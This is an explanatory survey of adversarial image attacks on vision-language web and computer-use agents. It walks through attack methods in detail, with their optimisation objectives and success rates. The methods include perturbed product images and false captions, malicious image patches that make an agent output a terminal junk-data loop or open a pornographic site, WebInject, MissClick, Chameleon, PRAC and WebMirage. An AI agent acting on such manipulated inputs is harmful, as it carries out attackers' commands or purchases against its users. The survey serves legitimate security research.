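Both figures are a little over half of the illusioning rates in the 2024 version, which were 34% and 18%, probably because the later figures also cover misdirection tasks, where this attack is of little use. Moving an image vector towards "a white cellphone" can make a black phone look white, but it is hard to think of a picture that would work as an instruction to leave a review. The 2024 version reports no misdirection results for the CLIP attack.

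The 19% also gives a real example of edge weights. With 38% of GPT-4o's captions favouring the attacker, the two weights are 0.38 and 0.19. GPT-4o also received the altered picture in the screenshot, and the picture could have influenced its choice directly, so these weights do not quite mean that it ignored half of the false captions.

Using several surrogates made a large difference. When the attacker's goal concerned something visible, such as colour or object type, 71% of the altered images led GPT-4V to write a caption equivalent to the attacker's text. With only one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, the rate was 9% to 31%, depending on the encoder. With all four encoders but no negative text, it was 46%. These results are clearer evidence that the number of surrogates matters by itself than Zhang and colleagues' test was.

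All four models were more vulnerable when they wrote their own captions. In the 2024 version, the CLIP attack's illusioning rate rose from 21% to 43% on GPT-4V, from 12% to 32% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 18% to 26% on Claude 3 Opus. This could be because the model receives the altered picture alone when captioning it, rather than as a small part of a crowded screenshot. The caption is also text, and the captioner attack had already shown that these models readily act on text that contradicts a picture.

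Captions also raised GPT-4V's success on ordinary tasks from 60% to 77%. GPT-4o's success rose only from 73% to 74%, while the attack's success nearly doubled.

### Image size and nearby text

Wu and colleagues built a simpler test to find out what weakens the attack inside a screenshot. They placed an altered picture, followed by three unaltered pictures of other items, on a blank background and asked the VLM to select the picture that matched the attacker's description. They varied the size of the pictures and of the screenshot, and ran each combination with and without text about the original images.

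| Picture size in screenshot size, in pixels | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 55% | 38% |

Accurate text reduced the attack's success in every row, by 7 to 23 percentage points. Larger pictures helped the attacker. The picture's pixel count seems to matter as well as its share of the screenshot. With text present, a 256-pixel picture in the large screenshot succeeded more often than a 128-pixel picture in the small one, even though it took up a smaller share.

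The perturbation may account for little of the lowest figure without text, 29%, because a model choosing at random among four pictures would be right 25% of the time.

If the pictures and screenshots are square, the altered picture covers about 0.4% of the screenshot in the first row, 1.6% in the second, 6% in the third and 25% in the last. In VWA-Adv, the altered picture covers less than 5% of a page and usually has a title or description next to it. The closest match is therefore the first two rows of the text column, 13% and 33%, rather than the 55% at the other end of the table. Wu and colleagues point out that mobile apps tend to have larger pictures and less text, which would make them easier targets.

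*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested a newer transfer attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to choose a point on a simplified page in a single turn. Perturbed product images achieved an ASR of about 35–41%. This may be higher than the 10% for GPT-4o without captions partly because the attack is better and partly because it didn't have to get an agent through a whole task.

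### Evaluators and tree search

Developers added components to catch the many mistakes that agents made. A reflexion agent uses an evaluator, a model that judges whether a finished attempt has met the user's request. If it hasn't, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and tries again. A tree search agent explores several possible actions before committing to one, using a model called a value function to score where each action leads.

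Wu and colleagues attacked agents with an added evaluator or value function, both when that component was clean and when it was also under attack. The attack succeeded 31% of the time against the basic GPT-4o agent with a captioner. Adding a clean evaluator lowered the rate to 25%, and adding a clean value function lowered it to 26%. When the attack also reached the added component, the rate rose to 36% with the evaluator and 38% with the value function.

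A clean evaluator can detect that the wrong planter is in the basket and have the agent start over. A clean value function can give that branch of the search a low score before the agent commits to it. An evaluator under attack approves attempts in which the attacker has succeeded, and it can also reject attempts in which the agent did what the user wanted, which gives the attacker another chance.

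A simple calculation shows roughly how large these effects could be. Suppose the agent gets one retry, and each attempt independently has a 31% chance of ending in the attacker's favour. A perfect evaluator would reject any attempt that favoured the attacker, so the attacker would have to succeed twice in a row, and the rate would fall to 0.31², or about 10%. An evaluator entirely under the attacker's control would reject any attempt that didn't favour the attacker, so one success in two attempts would be enough, and the rate would rise to 1 − 0.69², or about 52%.

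The measured rates of 25% and 36% are much closer to the original 31%. Real evaluators make errors in both directions, and the attempts are not independent. The same altered image is still on the page at the second try, so an agent misled by a false caption once will probably be misled again.

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 15% and 20%, but these are relative to the starting rate. The absolute increases are about five and seven percentage points. Five points is ten of the 200 tasks, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their exact size.

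In the configurations that Wu and colleagues tested, the harm came from an extra component that took in the attacker's content, and the same component helped when it was clean. This doesn't mean that more computation makes an agent less safe. The survey comes close to that conclusion when it describes a trade-off between extra reasoning steps and robustness, although it limits the claim to those configurations.

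The evidence is mixed on whether letting a single model reason for longer protects it from attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on OpenAI's o1 models generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. One of their tests used images from the 2023 Bard attack that Wu and colleagues adapted, but the model only had to label the images, and these were the only experiments in which they used special prompting. On the much newer GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues' image attack worked slightly better with high reasoning effort than with none.

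Later research has also studied attacks on models that judge other models' work. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) adapts several existing image attacks to target these judges. One optimises a perturbation that moves an image towards a chosen text, much as the CLIP attack does, but aims to raise the score the judge gives.

### Tasks the agent could already solve

Wu and colleagues started from VisualWebArena tasks that their best agent, GPT-4V with a captioner, had already solved. If the agent had failed most tasks without any interference, they could tell little about an attack from another failure. When they ran the agent on these tasks again, it succeeded 82% of the time rather than 100%, because the commercial models' outputs varied between runs even with randomness set to zero.

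This selection probably raised the ASR above what a random sample of tasks would have given in 2024, because an agent that gets lost on a website is unlikely to complete the user's goal or the attacker's. Current agents get lost less often, so the selection should matter less for them.

It also complicates comparisons between models, because the tasks suited GPT-4V with a captioner. Gemini 1.5 Pro with a captioner completed only 62% of them without an attack, and the captioner attack achieved its illusioning goals 56% of the time, compared with 75% on GPT-4V. Some of Gemini's apparent resistance may be a lower ability to finish tasks of any kind. Wu and colleagues make the same point about agents without captions, which are worse at ordinary tasks and harder to attack.

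The starting page has a more direct effect on the results. For each task, the researchers randomly picked an image the agent had encountered while completing the user's request. They then started the run on the page containing that image instead of the site's homepage, so the agent always received it. A real seller can't ensure that an agent will open a page showing the listing. If agents did so in one of every ten sessions with a relevant request, an ASR of 31% would mean success in about 3% of all sessions with such a request.

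Even a low success rate may be worthwhile for a seller, who has to compute the image only once. Wu and colleagues retested images that had already worked by giving the agent a different user request on the same page. The captioner attack worked again 87% of the time on GPT-4V and 67% on GPT-4o. The CLIP attack worked again between 56% and 70% of the time across the four models. An image that works for one request is therefore likely to work for others.

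Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the risk, because they adapted existing attacks and a determined attacker might find better ones. But their CLIP attack has done poorly on newer models. In Jiang and colleagues' main shopping comparison, GPT-4.1 chose the attacker's item in 19 of 100 rounds, Pixtral-Large in 14 and Qwen-2.5-VL in 11, against 12.5 expected by chance. In 2026, Han and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' method to several open models and counted only the click the browser executed. The attack succeeded between 8.9% and 15.6% of the time.

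## Screenshots that make an agent output an attacker's command

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made a model describe a panda as a dog, but changing what a picture appears to show can't convey a command such as opening a terminal. Wu and colleagues planted written instructions through the agent's captioner, and GPT-4o mostly ignored them. An attacker who has the main model's parameters can bypass the captioner by choosing the exact text of a command and adjusting the image's pixels until the main model writes it.

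A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole command is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The attacker feeds the command's tokens to the model and uses gradients to find pixel changes that make each next token more likely. This objective has no term for what the picture shows, so the model might still caption the picture correctly if asked.

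Long commands are harder to produce than short ones. If each token in a 33-token command has a probability of 97%, the whole command has a probability of 37%. The effect of this depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the command would appear every time. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the command would appear 37% of the time.

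### Malicious image patches

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacks operating-system agents, which control a whole computer rather than just a browser. It uses Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment that runs Python code written by the model. Under the environment's standard prompt, the model has the user's full permission to execute any code the task needs.

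A malicious image patch (MIP) is a region of the screen with faint pixel changes, unlike the patches in robot attacks, which repaint an area. Aichberger and colleagues put one in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and another in a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. Their first target command, 33 tokens long, opens a terminal and starts an endless loop that writes junk data. The second, 52 tokens long, opens a browser and goes to a pornographic website.

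Each command is a complete short program, so one output from the model is enough to trigger the whole sequence of actions. Earlier attacks pushed an agent towards a harmful goal and relied on it to work out the steps, but Aichberger and colleagues found that an agent hijacked this way often failed to write a working program.

They looked for the change δ that minimises

L( f( t, q(a + δ) ), y )

Here y is the command and f is the agent's VLM. The text input t contains the user's request, the system prompt, notes on earlier steps and a list of screen elements. The screenshot a already has numbered boxes drawn on it, q is the resizing step, and L is a loss that falls as y becomes more probable. The attack also has to meet three constraints:

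- δ is zero outside the region the attacker controls, and it changes no colour value by more than 25 out of 255. This is a looser limit than the 16/255 common in other attacks, although on the wallpaper the changes fade towards the corners and the limit averages about 3/255.
- The altered pixels are whole numbers between 0 and 255, because a screenshot can't store anything finer.
- The screen parser produces the same output as before, and none of its boxes overlap the altered region.

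The screen parser, which draws the boxes and writes the list, found 18 elements on the desktop and 62 on the Bluesky page. An attacker can't compute gradients through it, so Aichberger and colleagues ran it once, kept its output fixed and optimised the pixels underneath. This works only if the parser draws the same boxes on the altered picture, since different boxes would change both the image and the text that the model receives. They checked the boxes at regular intervals and never found a change, probably because the pixel changes were so small.

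Resizing is an obstacle for the attacker because it blends neighbouring pixels. If an attacker brightens one pixel and darkens the next, shrinking the image may cancel out the two changes. A full screenshot measured 3,239 × 2,159 pixels, more than the model accepts, so the agent had to shrink it. Aichberger and colleagues replaced the agent's resizing step with a similar one that gradients can pass through, so the optimisation favoured changes that survive shrinking.

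### New requests, layouts and parsers

Aichberger and colleagues first optimised each patch for one request and one screenshot. Each patch always worked on that pair. With new requests, the patches worked 31% to 100% of the time, depending on the patch and the temperature. They never worked on new screenshots, even though these differed only in the position of the desktop icons or the other posts on the page.

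They then optimised patches jointly across 12 requests and 12 screenshots, and tested them on 12 new requests combined with 12 new screenshots. They also replaced the parser, OmniParser, with one that had not been used in the optimisation.

| Patch and command | New requests and layouts, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 | New parser as well, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
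| Wallpaper, junk-data loop | 100% | 89% | 59% | 36% |
| Wallpaper, website | 100% | 90% | 40% | 24% |
| Bluesky picture, junk-data loop | 100% | 75% | 62% | 29% |
| Bluesky picture, website | 100% | 84% | 98% | 71% |

An output counted as a success only if it matched the command exactly. Each row covers a single patch, so the spread in the last two columns, from 24% to 98%, may be due more to the individual patches than to wallpapers or social media.

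The new layouts were also fairly easy for the attack. The wallpaper stayed the same and no icon covered the patch. The altered picture was always in the first post on the page, and it filled more than a tenth of the screenshot. A wallpaper patch must also be visible when the agent takes a screenshot, and an open window could hide it.

An agent will often encounter an altered picture partway through a task, when its input also contains notes on what it has done so far. To test this, Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest content on Bluesky, starting from an empty desktop, and inserted the patches into its screenshots once it had reached the site. At temperature 0, the junk-data patch worked 100% of the time on layouts used in the optimisation and 67% of the time on new ones. The website patch worked 61% of the time on the layouts used in the optimisation and 42%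 on new ones. Both patches had worked every time when the agent encountered them at its first step, so the notes probably interfered.

Aichberger and colleagues also describe a possible computer worm, in which a hijacked agent reposts the altered picture for other agents to find. They did not build or test one.

### From page pixels to a screenshot

In *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead runs a website, or has broken into one, and can change the code of a whole page. The attacker wants to make a visiting web agent perform one chosen action, such as clicking a particular point on the screen.

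The attacker controls the colour values that the browser computes for the page, but the computer converts them before the page appears, so the screenshot contains different values. The conversion depends on the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how that type of monitor displays colour. The same page therefore produces slightly different screenshots on an Apple monitor and a Dell one. People rarely notice these differences, but an optimised perturbation consists of equally slight ones.

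Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations on screenshots, as earlier attacks had done, and then added them to the page's own pixels. The attack had a 0% success rate on all five models they tested.

To account for the conversion, they minimised a loss that includes it:

Σ −log Pr( a* | p, r(M(I + δ)), H )

Here, I is the page as the browser computes it, M is the colour conversion for one monitor, r is resizing, and a* is the action the attacker wants. The sum covers a set of likely user requests p, a set of monitors, and a set of invented histories H, which are lists of actions the agent might already have taken. Gradients can't pass through the real colour conversion, so for each monitor Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it, using 16,240 before-and-after pairs of images. The attacker doesn't need to own the monitors, because their colour profiles are often public.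 Wang and colleagues also replaced the original resizing with a differentiable version, as in the MIP attack.

A perturbation made for a large desktop monitor would partly fall outside a laptop's screen, so the attack alters only the area that all the chosen monitors share. The success rate fell slightly as the number of monitors grew.

Code added to the page then draws the perturbed version in the visitor's browser and places the original buttons and links, now fully transparent, on top of it. A human visitor sees an ordinary page that still responds to clicks.

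Wang and colleagues tested their attack on real and computer-generated pages, and counted it as successful only if the agent's output matched the chosen action exactly, including the coordinates. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 96.3% to 97.5% of the time on five open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters, compared with 2.5% to 34.5% for pop-ups containing written instructions.

These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. In the main test, Wang and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each combination of page, request and action, and for a single type of monitor. Rewording the request made little difference. On one set of pages, it lowered the rate on Google's Gemma 3 from 98.8% to 95.7%. But the test pages were saved copies and the target point was random, so a click could count as a success without achieving anything.

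The 97% is also less alarming because the attacker controls the page, and someone who can rewrite a page can already change where its buttons lead. The perturbation lets them treat agents differently from people, for example by making agents click on advertisements that human visitors would ignore. This is useful for fraud, but the attacker gains less than someone who can run code on a stranger's computer using only one picture on another company's site.

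### Clicks written as digits

Many agents write a click as coordinates, one digit at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click 100 times as far as changing the last digit by one. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) redirects clicks to a chosen button or field by raising the probability of each target digit. It therefore gives the hundreds digit 100 times the weight of the last one.

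The attack targeted two open models, OS-Atlas and UGround, which find where to click in a screenshot. It succeeded 44.9% of the time on OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround. With equal weights for all digits, the rates were 35.2% and 50.7%. An objective that treated every token of the answer alike, as WebInject's does, reached only 13.1% and 15.6%. WebInject achieved much higher rates on other models with 25 times as many optimisation steps, so an attacker with enough time may not need the weighting.

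When Ran and Zhao applied simple image processing, either JPEG compression or blur, to the finished images, the attack's success rate fell to between 2.3% and 4.6%. They hadn't designed the perturbations to survive either change, and an attacker who did might succeed more often, just as WebInject's success rate rose from 0% to about 97% once it modelled the colour conversion.

This matters for the Bluesky patches because social media sites usually compress and rescale uploaded pictures, and a monitor's colour profile may alter them again. Aichberger and colleagues optimised their patches on captured screenshots, and their objective includes neither step. Wang and colleagues criticise the MIP attack for this reason, since nobody outside the user's computer can edit a screenshot. Their 0% result means that the rates in the table above may be too high for an uploaded picture, but it doesn't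 prove that a MIP would fail, because they tested perturbations of whole pages.

### What each attacker needs

| | MIP | WebInject | MissClick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | One picture on the screen | The code of a whole page | Every pixel of the screenshot |
| Has to know | The model's parameters and roughly what else is on the screen | The model's parameters, likely requests, and the monitor's size and colour profile | The model's parameters, the exact screenshot and the request |
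| Doesn't have to know | The exact request, the exact layout or the agent's earlier steps | The exact wording of the request or the agent's earlier steps | Not applicable |
| Success means | The output matches a whole program | The output matches one action | The click lands on a chosen element |

The MIP attacker needs the least control, but the agent has to come across the picture. Aichberger and colleagues argue that rare encounters could still do serious harm, because if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This applies only to users whose agents run on a model the attacker has optimised for. Han and colleagues name control of the entire page as one of WebInject's main assumptions, and Wang and colleagues accept that this assumption may not hold on highly trusted sites such as Amazon.

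All three attacks require access to the model's parameters. This assumption is plausible because many people run open models on their own computers, but it excludes the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Why an attack on an open model may fail on a closed one

Aichberger and colleagues optimised one wallpaper patch on three Llama 3.2 models at once: the basic and instruction-tuned 11-billion-parameter models and the instruction-tuned 90-billion-parameter model. With new requests and layouts, the patch worked every time at temperature 0 and at least 93% of the time at temperature 1. It never worked at any temperature on the basic 90-billion-parameter model, which they had left out of the optimisation, even though that model has the same developer, family and size as one of the three. A closed model from another company is likely to differ much more from the models used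 in the optimisation.

Other results also suggest that adversarial images transfer poorly between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 VLMs and found that image jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, rarely worked on models they weren't optimised on. When Ran and Zhao transferred their images between OS-Atlas and UGround, the targeted success rate was 3.4% in one direction and 8.7% in the other. *MIRAGE* (2026), another white-box attack on web agents, describes its transfer to black-box models as inherently limited because it prioritises stealth.

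*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but the second network's internal vectors are a rotated copy of the first's. Any change to the input then affects both networks equally. But if an attacker finds a change to the first network's vectors and adds the same numbers to the second's, the change points in a different direction there. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or about 1.2% for vectors of length 4,096. The effect is also as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

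Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM's language model in much this way. The language model receives text as tokens, but it receives an image as vectors from that VLM's own projector. In their experiments, text jailbreaks could transfer between VLMs, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Image jailbreaks transferred only between VLMs whose projected image vectors had a similar geometry.

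Real networks have more in common than random rotations of each other would, and attacks that change what an image appears to show often transfer between them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. These attacks probably transfer because all the models learned what a dog looks like, so pixels that lead one model to recognize a dog tend to have the same effect on the others. But nothing in their training would make the same meaningless pattern produce a particular 33-token program in all of them.

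The earlier caption tests showed that, even for descriptions, attacks with exact goals transfer less often than attacks with loose ones. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counted a success only when the similarity score reached 0.9, and its best attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time on closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A command is a stricter goal still when every token has to be correct. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) had the much looser goal of influencing which listed item an agent chooses, and its images also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models used to make them.

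The high success rates of MIP and WebInject therefore don't show whether the attacks work on closed models. Wang and colleagues didn't test any because they lacked the computing power to optimise on several surrogates.

Images can also hijack closed models. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) lay the instruction over the picture as faint text and add a perturbation that moves the image's features towards those of a picture of the same words. The image then contains features that other models have also learned to read. They tested this on image-understanding tasks, not on agents' actions. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) introduced an attack that needs no access to the model's parameters and can make the model produce malicious tool calls, which operate other software. It succeeded more than 47% of the time on GPT-5.5,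 even though the user's request was unrelated to the attacker's task.

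## Making an agent pick the attacker's item on a page that changes

The malicious image patches and WebInject were each optimised for one exact output, such as a short program or a click at a specific point on the screen. A seller who wants a web agent to pick a particular product can't fix the output in advance, because the product's position on the page can change between visits, and the number the agent has to click can change with it.

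The seller also can't choose what the user asks for or which products appear alongside. Jiang and colleagues' attack worked under these conditions without access to the victim model's parameters, but the altered image raised GPT-4.1's selection rate by only seven percentage points. Three attacks that use the model's parameters have had much larger effects.

### Optimising on simulated pages

In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched a Chinese shopping site for "Apple" twice and found the same product in different places, next to different items. They developed an attack called Chameleon for pages like these. The attacker is an ordinary user who uploads one picture and knows the site's general layout.

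Chameleon generates a new page for every optimisation step. A language model first turns the site's code into an empty template. The attacker fills it with the altered picture and random items from a collection of more than 5,000 taken from the site. A second model then writes a request that a user might make on that page.

The attack also tries to stop the surrounding items from distracting the model. Each time a language model writes a token, it computes attention weights over the tokens before it, including those that represent the screenshot, and takes more information from those with larger weights. Chameleon minimises

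L_CE(a, â) + λ · A_out / A_in

The first term falls as the agent's output a becomes more likely to match the attacker's command â. In the second term, A_in is the average attention weight on the altered picture and A_out is the average on the rest of the screenshot. The coefficient λ sets how much their ratio counts.

In Chameleon, the command was always to open a particular web address, which is the same wherever the picture appears. Chameleon therefore handles changes in the picture's position and surroundings, but not changes in labels.

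Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on simulated versions of six sites, including Amazon and the Chinese social network RedNote, with 1,200 test pages per site. They counted an output as a success only if it matched the command exactly.

| Model | Attack optimised without a page | MIP | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
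| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

In Aichberger and colleagues' own tests, MIP worked every time on new layouts at temperature 0, but the altered picture always stayed in the same place. Moving it seems to have removed most of the effect. The comparison still favoured Chameleon, because MIP was optimised on only 12 hand-made screenshots per picture and the test pages came from Chameleon's own simulator, though the pictures and requests were new. Chameleon's perturbation budget was 32/255, twice the usual limit.

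The simulated pages mattered more to the attack's success than the attention term. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated pages with 100 manually collected screenshots, the success rate on OS-Atlas fell from 32.6% to 16.7%. Removing the attention term lowered it only to 28.0%. On LLaVA-1.5, the rate fell from 50.1% to 34.0% with the screenshots and to 42.6% without the attention term.

They also ran one live demonstration on an isolated copy of a music site. A UI-TARS agent opened the first recommended playlist when the picture was clean and went to the attacker's promotional page when it was altered. This shows that the attack can work on a running agent, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

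### Drawing attention to one product

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (PRAC) drops the target command. Its developers, Dominik Seip and Matthias Hein, reasoned that an attacker who can't predict the coordinates of the correct click can still make the model attend mostly to one picture.

They look for the altered picture that maximises the average of

log( Ψ(t, P) / Ψ(t, V) )

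Here t is a token of the model's output, P is the set of image tokens covering the attacker's picture, and V is the set covering the whole screenshot. Ψ sums the attention weights from t to each set, so the fraction is the picture's share of t's attention to the screenshot. The average covers every position on the page, random selections of competing products, and the parts of the model that attend most to images.

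The output tokens come from a text in which the model recommends the attacker's product. Seip and Hein made this text by having the model recommend any product, replacing that product's name with the attacker's, and letting the model finish the explanation. PRAC uses the text only to measure where the model's attention goes while it recommends the product, and doesn't try to make the text more likely.

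The test page showed five fashion products of the same kind, such as T-shirts, with names and sizes but no prices. The attacker's picture covered 6.7% of the page, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. Seip and Hein altered 40 pictures for each of four open models and showed each picture five times in every position. The agent's input also included the steps from opening the browser to reaching the shop.

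PRAC was compared with several other attacks. One used the same page variations as PRAC but maximised the probability of the recommendation text. Another, *TRAP* (2025), moves a picture's CLIP vector towards that of a favourable description, then uses an image generator to redraw the picture to match.

| Change to the product picture | How often the agent picked the product |
|---|---|
| None | 20.7% |
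| PRAC | 83.7% |
| Perturbation that makes the recommendation text more likely | 61.1% |
| The words "Choose this product" on the picture | 35.5% |
| Chameleon, adapted to this task | 31.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack | 19.7% |
| *TRAP* | 17.6% |

PRAC's advantage over the text-based perturbation was largest when the agent had to act without writing out its reasoning. In that setting, PRAC succeeded 80.8% of the time on Qwen3-VL, compared with 32.5% for the text-based perturbation. The text-based perturbation probably did worse because the agent no longer wrote the kind of text that it had made more likely.

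The agents were not choosing at random, even though the 20.7% selection rate for unaltered pictures is close to the 20% expected by chance. Without written reasoning, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL picked the first product almost every time. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) found similar habits in models that chose products from pictures of shelves, which favoured the letter A and certain positions. If a test always put the altered picture first, such a habit could look like a successful attack. Seip and Hein avoided this by putting the altered picture in every position equally often, and PRAC still raised the rate at which Kimi-VL selected it to 98.9%.

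Seip and Hein also checked whether the attack moved attention. On average, the picture's share of the attention rose from 6.4%, roughly its share of the page, to 21.2%. Even before the attack, the agents tended to choose products that received more attention. When the five products were ranked from most to least attention, the chosen product's average rank was between 1.4 and 2.2, depending on the model. Choices unrelated to attention would give an average of 3, although the paper puts it at 2.5. EvoCUA, the model whose choices followed attention least, was also the hardest to manipulate.

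PRAC was less effective on a page modelled on Airbnb, with eight listings that also showed prices, ratings and room types. It raised the average selection rate for the attacker's item from 11.2% to 50.5%. The rate was 89.4% on Qwen3-VL but 25.5% on GLM-4.6V. This page is harder to attack because the pictures are smaller, there are more positions, and the extra text gives the agent other reasons to choose a listing.

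Halving the budget to 4/255 also weakened the attack. In a test with 12 products, success on Qwen3-VL fell from 98.6% to 60.3% when the agent wrote out its reasoning, and from 86.0% to 36.3% when it didn't.

The EvoCUA results are the least certain because the agent often kept scrolling instead of choosing a product, and Seip and Hein left those runs out. With one group of prompts, this removed 38.4% of the clean runs and 30.0% of the attacked ones. If every omitted clean run had ended with the attacker's product and every omitted attacked run had ended without it, the agent would have chosen that product at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 50.9% and 51.0%. Even under this extreme assumption, the attack still has an effect with the other prompts.

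### Rebuilding the page and its labels

WebMirage (Han et al., October 2026) again uses a target command but recomputes it for every page. The attack is designed for agents that choose from a list of labelled elements.

The first step is to find the places where the attacker's picture could appear, which Han and colleagues call role slots. Two places belong to the same set if their contents serve the same purpose, such as showing a product, and are nearly equal in width and height. For example, a product picture could appear where any other product picture in the grid is, but not in the search box.

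At each optimisation step, WebMirage puts the attacker's picture in a random slot and fills the others with random competing pictures. It then rebuilds the list of elements the agent would receive, finds the label now on the attacker's item, and writes that label into the target command.

Suppose three blankets fill the three slots, which the agent numbers from left to right.

| Page | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Correct target |
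|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | Red | Attacker's | Click [3] |
| B | Attacker's | Striped | Green | Click [1] |
| C | Red | Attacker's | Grey | Click [2] |

A perturbation might give "3" a probability of 90% on all three pages and each other number 5%. The agent would then usually pick the attacker's blanket on page A, but a competitor's on pages B and C. If the target is always "Click [3]", the average loss (the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability) is still only 0.11, so the optimisation looks almost finished.

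A second perturbation gives the correct number a probability of 70% on each page and the other two 15% each. With the fixed target, its loss is 1.38, so the optimisation would choose the first perturbation. With the rebuilt targets, its loss is 0.36, against 2.03 for the first, so the optimisation would choose the second. To succeed, a perturbation now has to make the model choose whichever number belongs to the altered picture, instead of encoding a particular number.

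### Scoring only the tokens that cause the click

The agent's parser keeps only the command, so if an attack tries to reproduce the model's whole answer, including its reasoning, much of the optimization is wasted on words the parser discards.

Han and colleagues use dataflow analysis, a method of tracing values through a program's code, to find which words in the model's answer affect the agent's action. The analysis starts where the agent's code receives the answer and follows each piece of text through searches and replacements toward the function that controls the browser. In one of the agents, only the element's label, the type of action and an optional value reach that function.

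The full objective is to find the change δ, within the perturbation budget, that minimises

E over k and z of [ L_action( I(v + δ, k, z), q_k, y_k ) ]

where

L_action = −(1/K) Σⱼ log P( y^(aⱼ) | all earlier tokens of y, I, q )

E is the average over random pages. The screenshot I is made from the attacker's picture v, its slot k, and the competing pictures z. The text input q_k includes the rebuilt list of elements, and y_k is the target answer with the correct label. a₁ to a_K are the positions of the K tokens that reach the browser, and L_action is computed only on those tokens.

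The reasoning in the target answer is still context for the tokens that follow it. When the attack runs, the perturbation has to work with whatever reasoning the model itself writes.

Han and colleagues ran WebMirage with and without this restriction. Scoring the whole answer gave an average attack success rate of 70.4%. Scoring only the relevant tokens raised it to 91.9% and shortened the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average. Optimisation with the shorter target also took less than a third as many passes through the data, and with the longer target it had not converged when the researchers stopped.

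### Results on 2,250 tasks

The tests covered 2,250 tasks, 1,710 of them on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the care-services site Care.com. On these sites, two agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, each ran on five open models. The other 540 tasks used VisualWebArena's shop and the open model CogVLM, with two ways of listing the page's elements. Han and colleagues swapped in the altered picture through their own browser on the public sites, so no other visitor received it.

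An attack succeeded if the browser clicked the attacker's item. With a budget of 16/255, WebMirage succeeded 90.0% of the time on SeeAct, 85.4% on WebVoyager, and 96.2% and 95.8% on the two VisualWebArena agents, an average of 91.9%. Chameleon, the strongest of three earlier attacks, averaged 17.4%.

These rates come from what Han and colleagues call seen pages, whose arrangement the attacker had already used during optimisation, although the users' requests were new. On unseen pages, the altered picture is in another slot or appears with different items. The table gives results for SeeAct, averaged over its five models.

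| Type of site | WebMirage, seen | WebMirage, unseen | Chameleon, seen | Chameleon, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 93.8% | 91.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 18.4% | 8.2% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

WebMirage lost only a few percentage points on unseen pages, but an unseen page can be very similar to a seen one. A more controlled test used 420 shopping tasks with four suitable products each. When the attacker's item stayed in the same position, the attack's success rate was 97.4% with one new competitor and 91.4% with three. When the position and the competitors both changed, the rate fell to 80.0% for the largest change of position. For a seller who can't predict the page at all, 80% is probably a better estimate of the success rate than 91.9%.

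Rewording the request only slightly reduced the attack's success. When Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite each request 30 times without changing its meaning, average success fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. When the attacker's item was irrelevant to the request, such as a blanket when the user wanted a lamp, agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases.

Once the agent clicked the attacker's item, it usually went on to complete the purchase, booking or selection. In full runs with SeeAct, it did both 86.9% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the click alone. Login requirements, pop-ups and pages that failed to load caused most of the failures after the click. The agent moved away from the attacker's item in only 9.4% of those failures.

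### Why the earlier attacks scored so low

In Han and colleagues' retest, Wu and colleagues' method had success rates between 8.9% and 15.6%, far below the 67% it reached with false captions on GPT-4V. The retest used smaller open models and counted only clicks on one particular item, not goals achieved by the end of the run.

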